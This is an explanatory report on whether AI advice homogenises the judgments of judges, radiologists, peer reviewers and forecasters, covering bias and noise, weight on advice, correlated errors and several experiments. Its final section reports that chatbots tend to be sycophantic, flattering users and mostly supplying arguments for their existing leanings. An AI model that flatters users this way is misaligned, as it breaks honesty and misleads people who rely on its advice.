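# Whether AI advice makes human decision-makers' judgments more alike

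## What does it mean for judgments to be alike, and how alike are they without AI?

People who make consequential decisions now often see a computer's answer before settling on their own. A judge deciding on bail may have a score for the chance that the defendant will reoffend. A radiologist may have a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, and a scientist reviewing a paper may have a draft from a language model, a program that generates text. The person usually makes the final decision. Because one system, or a few similar ones, can advise a whole profession, researchers ask how this shared advice affects the group as well as each member. The members may agree more, and they may be right more often. They may also make the same mistakes, which would weaken any arrangement where one person is supposed to catch another's errors or abuses. None of these changes implies the others,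 so telling them apart requires a few definitions and an estimate of how much people agreed before they had the software.

### One case, forty-five sentences

In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentenced the same defendants on paper. They worked from presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted people, with names, places and dates altered. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) could rank the sentences of forty-five judges for Case 1, which came from a category covering extortion and racketeering. The sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine, and the middle sentence was ten years and $50,000. Twelve judges chose fifteen years or more, and twelve chose eight years or less.

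*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, different people reach the same judgment on the same case, whether or not the judgment is right. There was little agreement in Case 1. *Noise* is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, either between people or within one person over time. Calling variation unwanted depends on a view of the task, since someone who thinks a judge's own philosophy ought to shape a sentence would call the same spread discretion. *Bias* is error that a group's judgments share in the same direction. If four years was the just sentence in Case 1, nearly all the judges were biased towards severity, but nobody can tell that from the forty-five numbers without knowing the right answer, and nobody does. The spread can be seen without a right answer, which is why so much of the evidence on judges and reviewers concerns agreement.

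*Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of judgments or texts across people, whatever happens to their quality. If all forty-five judges had moved to ten years, or all to twenty, their judgments would have homogenised.

The last term, *error correlation*, is the tendency of different people to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. It needs cases with a right answer. Suppose that two pairs of radiologists each read 100 chest X-rays and say whether the patient has pneumonia (the numbers are invented):

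| | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Second pair | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose two pairs of readers each judge the same 100 scans, and each pair agrees on 80. The first pair is wrong together on 5 scans and the second on 40. On a yes-or-no question, one of two disagreeing readers must be right, so if the readers in each pair are right equally often when they disagree, each reader in the first pair is right on 85 scans and each in the second on 50, which is no better than chance. A hospital that sends only the disagreements to a third reader would miss the 5 shared errors from the first pair and the 40 from the second. Chance accounts for some of the second pair's shared errors, since two readers who each err on half the scans, with no connection between their errors, would still both be wrong on about 25. The other 15 reflect correlation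 between the readers' errors.

Chance also inflates agreement. Two doctors who each pick one scan in ten at random and call it diseased will agree on 82 scans in 100 on average, mostly because both call most scans healthy. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*. They subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says yes, from the observed agreement, then divide by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means complete agreement. In *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection*, eleven experts looked for collapsed lungs in the same 48 ultrasound cases, and a version of kappa for more than two readers was 0.695 with one imaging mode and 0.577 with another. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, so people who make identical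 mistakes get the same perfect score as people who make none.

### How bias and noise add up to error

Where a true value exists, the two kinds of error combine exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the group's average judgment minus the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments around that average. Each person's error is the bias plus that person's deviation from the average. When these errors are squared and averaged over the group, the cross term is zero because the deviations sum to zero, so the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

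Two appraisers value a flat worth $490,000, one at $500,000 and the other at $540,000. In thousands of dollars, their errors are 10 and 50, so the mean squared error is (100 + 2,500) / 2 = 1,300. Their average appraisal is 520, which gives a bias of 30 and accounts for 900 of the 1,300. Each appraisal is 20 from that average, so noise accounts for the other 400.

People's *weight on advice* measures how far they move toward it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. If both appraisers see the same computer estimate and give it a weight of 1, their appraisals become identical and the noise disappears. The mean squared error falls to 900 if the estimate is 520, but rises to 2,500 if it is 540. The appraisals agree perfectly in both cases, so an observer who saw only them could not tell whether the advice had made them more accurate.

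Advice can make individual judgments more accurate on average without improving the group's answer. The second appraiser moved closer to the truth and the first moved further from it. Their mean squared error fell, but a bank that averaged the two appraisals would get 520 both before and after the advice. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, express the same identity in terms of the group's error, which equals the average individual error minus "predictive diversity", the spread of individual judgments around their mean. They describe how common decision aids can reduce both. If individual error falls by more than diversity does, the group's answer improves. If diversity falls by more, the group's answer gets worse, even though its members may be improving.

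### When likeness is wanted

Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity as a departure from the principle that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge he gets. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) review the psychology of inconsistent judgment and note that insurers and credit-rating agencies likewise expect their staff to judge identical cases in much the same way. The researchers also point to settings where variation is indispensable because it can reflect differences in people's knowledge, life experience, and political or moral outlook.

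A second opinion is useful only because the second person may notice what the first one missed. If both miss the same things, the second reading takes just as much work, but the two readings together catch fewer errors than the readers' separate records suggest.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose scientific papers by counting the references. The committees would be perfectly consistent but would choose badly. Since some errors are inevitable, Cortes and Lawrence ask whether anyone should prefer errors that everybody makes. Variation between committees can keep a particular type of paper from being rejected everywhere. There is a good reply from sentencing, where a man who gets twenty years when the next judge would have given him three is not helped by the error being unsystematic.

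A hospital can reasonably want its patients' diagnoses not to depend on who is on shift, and also want its second reader to make errors on different scans from the first. These two demands conflict only when readers make errors, because readers who are always right also always agree.

### Judges

Fifty judges, forty-three active and seven senior, took part in the Second Circuit experiment. They received thirty reports over six weeks, about as many sentences as they normally passed in half a year. Partridge and Eldridge treated the first twenty as broadly representative of the circuit's work. In sixteen of those twenty, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In twelve, they still disagreed after the five harshest and five mildest sentences were dropped.

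Because no real person went to prison, a tough judge could have been harsher than he would be in court. In response to this concern, Partridge and Eldridge reran the comparison on eight kinds of offence familiar across the circuit, using only judges with more than about five years on the bench, and found nearly the same spread. Parole would also have narrowed the real gap. In Case 1, sentences ranged from three to twenty years, but the time before a prisoner could apply for release ranged from one year to six years eight months. The experiment could also have understated the differences, because every judge read an identical report, whereas in practice different probation officers write up similar facts differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment approximated what happened in court reasonably well.

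They found that nearly all the judges were harsher than their colleagues on some cases and more lenient on others. Neither long experience nor discussing sentences with colleagues seemed to make them agree more.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, measured this with a national sample. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in late 1979 and gave each one sixteen invented cases described by seven facts, such as the offence, the criminal record and whether the offender was the ringleader. In the 208 interviews analysed, the facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time and the judge's general severity for 21%. The other 34% came from interactions, mostly because judges gave different weight to the same fact. For example, some thought bank robbery far worse than fraud and others did not. These disagreements accounted for about 23 points,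 which, added to general severity, means that differences between judges explained about as much of the variance as the facts of the case (44% against 45%). The study has two limits: real case files contain more than seven facts, and each judge saw each case only once, which makes it impossible to separate stable differences between judges from inconsistency within a judge.

Congress later created a commission to write federal sentencing guidelines, largely to reduce this disparity. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges with similar caseloads and estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges in average sentence fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. These gaps are smaller than the differences in Case 1, but an average over a caseload hides differences that cancel out, as when a judge is harsh on robbery and lenient on fraud.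 TRAC's *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021), an analysis of court records to December 2020 from a research centre at Syracuse University, still found wide differences between judges in some federal courthouses, and wide agreement in others.

### Radiologists

Medical diagnoses, unlike criminal sentences, can often be checked, because the patient either has the disease or does not. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. They used quasi-random assignment, meaning that nearly by chance, a patient's X-ray goes to one radiologist or another. Over many patients, each radiologist sees much the same mix of illness, so a difference in how often two of them diagnose pneumonia must come from the radiologists.

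Radiologists' rates of pneumonia diagnosis varied widely, and evidence from Chan and colleagues suggests that differences in skill explain a large part of the variation. The usual explanation would be preference, meaning that when two equally able doctors see the same shadow, the one who fears a missed case more will call it pneumonia. If doctors differed only in preference, those who diagnosed more often would miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms. But a less skilled radiologist can diagnose more often and still miss more cases. A rule that evened out radiologists' diagnosis rates would therefore leave the differences in their skill unchanged.

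Both sources of disagreement seem to be present among the eleven lung-ultrasound experts. One expert caught every collapsed lung but wrongly flagged more than ten normal cases, while another raised no false alarms but missed four collapsed lungs. That looks like a difference in caution, but the experts' overall accuracy also ranged from about 65% to 94%. Doctors also disagree with themselves. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a finding that pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy at different times correlated at only 0.61.

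### Peer reviewers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its reviewing by sending the same papers to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014. Of the 166 papers that both committees reviewed, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, and 22 papers were on both lists. Rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

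Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test on a larger scale in 2021, without telling the reviewers. The committees reached opposite recommendations on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random choices at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1%. This gives a kappa of about 0.34, a third of the way from chance to full agreement. That slightly overstates agreement, because the 882 include 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews and counted as agreements. Without them, the rate of disagreement is 26.6%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees marked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists.

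Reviewers disagree in a similar way to judges. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a part for the reviewer's general strictness, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's view of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Correcting for strict and generous reviewers therefore removes little of the variance, and about half of what remains comes from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers.

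It is harder to say whether that opinion is noise. The 2021 organisers showed the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the area chairs put the split down to a borderline paper, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. No one has a list of the papers that deserved to get in, so Cortes and Lawrence used later citations as a rough substitute. Citations correlated with reviewers' scores among the rejected papers they could trace but not among the accepted ones, so reviewers apparently recognise weak work better than they rank good work.

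Some of the disagreement was useful. In some split decisions in 2021, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work, that the other had overlooked. Four papers that one committee had accepted were ultimately rejected because of what the organisers judged a fatal flaw. If both committees had read papers in the same way, they might have accepted all four.

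### Errors that people already share

Decision-makers' judgments can be alike even without AI. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, three radiologists with 8, 15 and 22 years of experience looked for tuberculosis in the same patients. Of the 55 patients who had the disease, they missed 15, 17 and 9. All three missed the same five patients, whereas unrelated misses would have produced fewer than one such patient on average. Their false alarms also overlapped. All three correctly cleared 53% of the patients without tuberculosis, compared with the roughly 38% expected if their false alarms had been unrelated.

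This is one small comparison, but the reason behind it is general. Some scans are hard for everybody. In *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, ten physicians read nine scans containing cancers that emergency staff had missed. Each found between two and four, and the typical physician found two. Two physicians who each miss seven of the nine must share at least five misses. The choice of scans exaggerates the effect, because all nine were selected for cancers that someone had already missed.

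Shared training and shared sources, like hard cases, lead people to make the same errors. Atwell and Twyman give the example of graduate admissions, where assessors who all rely on test scores will all overlook whatever the scores leave out, even without a computer. AI advice adds to an existing positive correlation, and a study can measure how much it adds only by comparing assisted readers with unassisted ones, who already miss many of the same cases.

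## How does shared advice pull judgments together or push them apart?

How much likeness shared advice adds depends on what the advice is and how far each person moves towards it. Take a judge who would have given a sentence of h months without help, sees a recommendation of a months, and finally gives J months. With w as the weight on advice,

J = (1 − w)h + wa

A judge who starts at 12 months, sees a recommendation of 6 and settles on 9 has moved halfway to the recommendation, so w is 0.5. Psychologists also measure w this way. They ask for an estimate, show the person some advice, ask for a final estimate, and divide the distance the person moved by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) put the usual figure at around 0.3 in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*.

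### The spread across people

Now give the same recommendation to a whole court. Without help, the judges' sentences for this defendant average μ months, with a standard deviation of σ. Subtracting a from both sides of the equation gives J − a = (1 − w)(h − a), so each judge's distance from the recommendation shrinks by the factor 1 − w. Assume that a judge's weight has nothing to do with the sentence he first had in mind, and write E for an average over judges. The average of J − a is then E[1 − w](μ − a), and the average of its square is E[(1 − w)²](σ² + (μ − a)²). The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, equals the average square minus the squared average:

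Var(J) = E[(1 − w)²]σ² + Var(w)(a − μ)²

The term with σ² is what remains of the judges' original disagreement. The term with Var(w) is new disagreement, which arises because judges respond differently to the same recommendation. It grows with the distance between the recommendation and what the judges would have decided without it.

Suppose the judges' sentences average 12 months with a standard deviation of 2, and the software's recommendation is 6 months. If every judge gives the recommendation a weight of 0.5, Var(w) is zero and the variance of the sentences is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1. If half the judges adopt the recommendation and half ignore it, the variance is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 36 = 11, although the average weight is 0.5 and the average sentence is 9 months in both cases. The standard deviation rises to about 3.3, so a defendant's sentence depends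 more on which judge he gets than it did before the court had the software.

As with the two appraisers, the judges can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. When every judge gives the advice a weight of 0.5, their mean squared error rises from 4 to 10 if the right sentence was 12 months, but falls from 40 to 10 if it was 6 months.

When half the judges adopt the advice and half ignore it, the spread of their judgments widens if the recommendation is more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their original average. In the example, the recommendation is three standard deviations away, so the spread stays wider than it was without advice until eight in nine judges adopt it. Advice within one standard deviation of the average cannot widen the spread, however much judges differ in the weight they give it.

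Real people do vary in this way. In a conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments. They separated people who declined the advice, adopted it or settled somewhere between. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but participants and studies differed a great deal, and in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. A plausible mix of these responses is enough to cancel the narrowing. If 30% of the judges in the example ignored the recommendation, 60% moved two-fifths of the way towards it and 10% adopted it, the standard deviation would be about 2.2, slightly more than without advice.

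The formula leaves out two things that matter in practice. The weight a person gives the advice may depend on their starting point, since people tend to discount advice that is far from their own opinion. A judge who started at 10 months might then move halfway to the recommendation of 6 and give 8, while a colleague who started at 14 ignored it, and the gap would grow from 4 months to 6. The advice may also vary between people, as when two users ask a chatbot the same question and get different answers. If those answers have a variance of s², unrelated to the users' own views, the spread gains a further term, E[w²]s².

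### Better members, worse panel

Many institutions combine judgments, so the error of the combined answer matters as well as the spread. Take a large panel that averages its members' estimates. Each member's error has a variance of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, because members share training and sources. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each member and leaves the shared part, which has a variance of 0.3. Now everyone sees advice whose error also has a variance of 1 and has no connection with theirs, and everyone gives it the weight w. The advice is itself a shared error, so averaging does not reduce it:

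panel's error variance = 0.3(1 − w)² + w²

one member's error variance = (1 − w)² + w²

The correlation between two members' errors is the shared variance divided by a member's total variance, or the upper line divided by the lower one.

| Weight on advice | One member's error variance | Panel's error variance | Correlation between two members' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
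| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.232 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.65 |

When members give the advice a weight of 0.2, both their own judgments and the panel's become more accurate. At 0.5, each member's error variance halves, but the panel's is higher than it was without advice. A member who cares only about their own accuracy should choose 0.5, because the advice is exactly as accurate as they are. The panel does best at about 0.23, and any weight above 0.46 leaves it less accurate than it was without advice. Bailey and colleagues treat a 50% adjustment as the rational use of advice and the usual 30% as too small. For this panel, a 30% adjustment would be nearly ideal, giving the panel an error variance of 0.237.

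Visible disagreement doesn't protect the panel. If half the members adopt the advice and half ignore it, the panel's error variance is again 0.325, because in a large panel it depends only on the average weight members give the advice. This time, though, no individual member is more accurate on average.

The result depends on the panel being large and the advice being worse than the panel's own average. Independent advice with an error variance below 0.3 cannot make the panel's average less accurate at any weight. With three members, the unaided panel's error variance is 0.533, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 0.383. At that weight, the advice makes the panel worse only if it has at least 22 members. A pair of radiologists or a trio of reviewers is therefore likely to gain from advice of this quality if somebody averages their judgments. But the correlation between their errors still rises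 from 0.30 to 0.65, which makes each of them a weaker check on the others.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same pattern among real forecasters, although the shared advice came from other people. They studied Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could look at a page showing the current average forecast before entering their own, and Da and Huang tracked who had looked across 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. Users who looked relied less on their private information and made more accurate forecasts, but the average forecast became less accurate. Early mistakes stayed in the average because later users carried them forward.

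People who choose to look may know less to begin with, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the website. For randomly chosen stocks, randomly chosen users had to forecast without seeing the page, then could revise after seeing it. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and tied for one. Estimize made blind forecasting its standard method in November 2015, and its average forecast became more accurate over the following year. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the website's average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates, and 64% when they could not. Da and Huang point out that overconfidence can help, because overconfident users rely more on their own information, which keeps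 it in the average.

### When the AI makes the same mistakes as people

So far the advice has had errors of its own. An AI that learned from human records may instead make human errors. Suppose its error has a correlation of 0.3 with each member's, the same as the members have with one another. The panel's error variance becomes

0.3 + 0.7w²

which is higher than 0.3 at every weight above zero. At 0.2 it is 0.328, and at 0.5 it is 0.475. The individual members still improve, with their error variance falling from 1 to 0.65 at a weight of 0.5, while the correlation between them rises to 0.73. This AI is equivalent to one more panel member, and in a large panel one more member adds almost nothing to the average. Giving it half of everybody's weight replaces the views of many people with the view of one. With this level of accuracy, advice can help the large panel only if its errors are less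 like the members' errors than theirs are like each other's.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0, so the outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from earlier research.

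Spiro also compared the topics on which the models and Metaculus users tended to forecast too high or too low. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics. This would fit models that inherited human biases from their training data. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than any of the models, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. If newer models are still less accurate than a good crowd and share its biases, heavy reliance on them would make that crowd's forecasts worse.

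Spiro found no clear sign that AI models pulled a crowd's forecasts towards their own. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but their movement towards the eventual outcomes accounted for the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence either way.

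### What decides how far people move

People give more weight to advice when they expect the adviser to be good. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. No other characteristic of the person or task independently predicted the overall weight, and age, gender and national culture made no difference. A system with a good reputation can therefore raise the weight given to its advice across a whole profession.

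People also learn whom to trust from experience, which is difficult when they rarely find out who was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that in such cases people judge advisers' accuracy by whether the advisers agree with them, particularly on questions where they feel sure. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. Volunteers gave more credit to the accurate advisers even when nobody told them the answers.

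Judging advisers by how often they agree with you fails when you and the adviser make the same errors. Someone who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions will agree 62% of the time with an adviser who is right on 80%, if their errors are unrelated. An adviser who makes exactly the same errors as that person is right only 70% of the time but always agrees, and so looks more accurate. When Pescetelli and Yeung made the judgments correlated in later experiments, volunteers without feedback misjudged their advisers as this predicts.

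Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, studied the effects of machine advisers' similarity to humans with 901 online participants. They first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They used the answers to build artificial aids that were equally accurate but made different errors. Human-like aids were wrong on cases most people got wrong, "anti human-like" aids were wrong on cases most people got right, and others erred at random.

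Another 596 people judged 50 cases each, giving an answer before and after seeing an aid's advice. For the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right, so they could form a view of the aid. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched to it 43% of the time if the aid was human-like and 26% if it was anti human-like. They also rated the human-like aids as more accurate, although those aids weren't more accurate.

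The dissimilar aids nevertheless changed more answers, prompting people to switch on 15% of all cases, compared with 11% for human-like aids. This was because they contradicted people's first answers more often, on about 57% of cases rather than 26%. They also improved accuracy slightly more, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The effect on shared errors depended more on the kind of case than on the total number of changed answers. On hard cases, the human-like aid backed the majority's mistake and contradicted the minority who were right. The anti human-like aid corrected people on those cases but misled some of them on easy ones. People were readier to follow a human-like aid whether it was right or wrong, so similarity did not help them tell good advice from bad. It is uncertain how large these effects would be in a court or a clinic, because the aids were extreme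 by design and the participants were not professionals.

Heavy workloads probably also lead people to give advice more weight. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which people took more advice when a decision was difficult or they felt they knew little, and a person with five minutes for a file is likely to be in that position. This is an inference from the findings on difficulty, because they did not analyse caseload or time pressure as predictors. Following a recommendation may also protect decision-makers from blame, which gives officials a reason to adopt advice regardless of its accuracy.

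### Counting the same evidence twice

An adviser's agreement is good evidence that a decision-maker is right only if the adviser had some basis for the opinion that the decision-maker did not. *Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same facts.

Suppose a doctor is estimating how long a patient will stay in hospital. Her experience of similar patients suggests 4 days and the patient's chart suggests 10, and she rightly gives them equal weight, which makes 7. A program that reads the same chart also gives 10. If she counts its answer as a third piece of evidence, her estimate becomes (4 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 8, although she has learned nothing new. Two-thirds of any error in the chart now carries into her estimate instead of half, which raises her expected squared error by a ninth. The same happens to every colleague who reads the chart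 and then counts the program's output as separate evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models advice that partly overlaps with what the person already knows. The model has many small, separate clues. The person has some of them, the AI's output summarises some, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who understood the overlap would never do worse with the advice than without it. The model instead assumes a person who knows how accurate the AI is but ignores the overlap, so the effect of the advice depends on whether λ is above one half.

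When the overlap is below one half, most of what the AI contributes is new, and the advice always helps. Above one half, the AI must have at least (2λ − 1) times as much information as the person to help, where λ is the overlap. At an overlap of two-thirds, that is one-third as much. A weaker AI makes the person's judgment worse, because double-counting does more harm than the few new clues do good. Above a still higher overlap, the assisted person never beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In the doctor's case, where experience and the chart are equally informative, that threshold is 0.75.

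A better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws more clues from the same pool of records, the proportion that the person already knows stays about the same, so Amin and colleagues treat λ as a feature of the field of work. λ would change if the AI gained a new source, such as a sensor that the doctor doesn't have. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, though it cites evidence from radiologists' use of AI predictions. It also assumes that people give advice as much weight as its accuracy warrants, whereas most people in laboratory studies give it too little. Underweighting advice would offset some of the double-counting.

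People who consult several AI systems can mistake correlated answers for independent ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they always agree, and their answer is right 80% of the time. A user who sees only three matching answers cannot tell which case applies.

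## What happens in experiments when many people get the same advice?

The formulas above assume how much weight people give to advice. Experiments can measure that weight, as well as how advice changes the spread of a group's judgments. Few experimenters had measured the spread when Grgić-Hlača and colleagues planned their study of apartment prices. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people follow machine advice and whether it makes them more accurate.

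### Thirty apartments

In late 2022, the researchers recruited 660 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, and dropped 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 643 estimated the prices of the same 30 apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side from a few facts, such as floor area, number of rooms and monthly maintenance fee. They had first practised on ten other apartments, learning the listing price after each guess.

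Each volunteer then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. One group reviewed them one at a time without help. A second group did the same but saw a computer's estimate beside each apartment. That estimate came from a linear regression, a formula that gives each fact about an apartment a weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted the formula to other apartments in the same data and rounded its estimates to the nearest $100,000. On apartments held back for testing, the formula missed the price by $143,200 on average. The other three groups reviewed apartments in pairs.

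The table shows how much closer the volunteers' estimates came to the listing price (accuracy) and to the average of everyone's estimates for the same apartment (consistency).

| How volunteers reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the computer's estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
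| In random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| In pairs they had ranked unusually | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| In such pairs, with a note saying so | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

The gains from unaided review and from random pairs were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared with unaided review, the computer's estimate improved accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations and consistency by 0.70. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.5 medium. Volunteers who adopted the formula's figure also adopted its error, so some of the new agreement was probably agreement on mistakes, although these were smaller on average than the mistakes the volunteers had made alone.

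To choose the selected pairs, the researchers used a program that predicted which of two apartments most people would think more expensive. They had trained it on the answers of a separate group of 800 volunteers, who looked at 1,000 pairs of apartments and said which one in each pair cost more. When a volunteer in the experiment had priced two apartments in the opposite order from the prediction, the program showed them side by side and let the volunteer reconsider, without giving a price or ranking. For example, it would show someone two apartments they had priced at $600,000 and $900,000 if it predicted that most people would think the first more expensive.

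The selected pairs raised both accuracy and consistency by about 0.15 standard deviations each. Telling volunteers that most people would disagree with their ranking made no significant difference. Because random pairs did not help, the improvement must have come from the choice of pairs, which reflected the majority's opinion without stating it. Selected pairs were as effective as the computer's estimates at correcting the order in which people ranked the apartments. All three kinds of help reduced ranking errors by about five percentage points.

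The method needs no record of true prices, so a committee could use it when nobody knows the right answer. But it pulls people towards the majority even when the majority is wrong. This was mostly harmless with apartments, because the program trained on the majority's opinions picked the more expensive apartment 88.5% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that the method could silence minorities when people's judgments reflect their backgrounds or moral views.

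Machine advice does not always make people agree more. In a pilot, the same researchers gave volunteers advice that was right only 58% of the time on criminal cases from a data set on COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. Agreement rose on some cases and fell on others, with no significant change overall. It typically fell where volunteers had started with the right answer and wrong advice led some of them to switch. For example, if 90% of people start out right and a third of them switch, a 90–10 split becomes 60–40. The model of advice-taking in the previous section also predicts a drop in agreement when advice is far from the group's starting point and only some people follow it.

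### What people know and the AI does not

A group can become more accurate and more consistent while losing the ability to catch the AI's errors. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this loss in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. In the experiments, people with AI advice became more accurate individually and their choices converged, but they had less "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not.

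All three can happen at once, as in this invented example. An AI and a person each judge 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI gets 80 right.

| | Person alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of the 80 cases the AI gets right | 58 | 78 |
| Right, out of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Right in total | 70 | 83 |

With advice, the person gets 13 more answers right overall but catches only 5 of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from 12. Suppose 25 such people vote on each case, and their errors are linked only through the AI. Without advice, the majority is right on about 96 cases. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right on the cases the AI gets wrong, so the majority is usually right on those too. With advice, each voter's chance on those cases falls to 25%, and the few who notice an error are nearly always outvoted. The majority is then right on only about 80 cases,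 which is no better than the AI and slightly worse than the average voter.

Fügener and colleagues simulated group decisions using their experimental data, and the groups with AI assistance were far less effective than the groups without it. The simulation combined people's choices without discussion. In a real panel, the one person who saw the error might persuade the others. A panel of three also has less accuracy to lose than a crowd, as with the averaged estimates in the previous section. The researchers suggest that personalising the advice can protect the group's accuracy.

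According to Purdue University, Gupta, one of the four researchers, has since argued more broadly that over-reliance on AI tools erodes the specialised knowledge people gain from experience and makes their thinking more alike. That may be true, but people's choices during an experiment cannot show whether professionals lose expertise over years of work.

### A flattering chatbot that narrowed the gap

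The apartment formula gave everybody the same price for the same apartment, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. Language models also tend to agree with users, flatter them and supply arguments for what they already think, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If a single system repeats each user's own opinion back to them, its advice could make their judgments less alike.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults from Prolific. Each participant faced ten of 30 decision problems from earlier research, including dividing money between savings and a stock fund, working out a tax bill and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each problem, they first said which way they were leaning. On some problems they then decided without help, and on others they first talked for about three minutes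 with an ordinary chatbot or with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The participant's first message told the chatbot which way they leaned.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposing leanings closer together. Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned towards a higher number averaged 1.03 standard deviations above those of people who leaned towards a lower one. A chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard. It grew noticeably in one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee.

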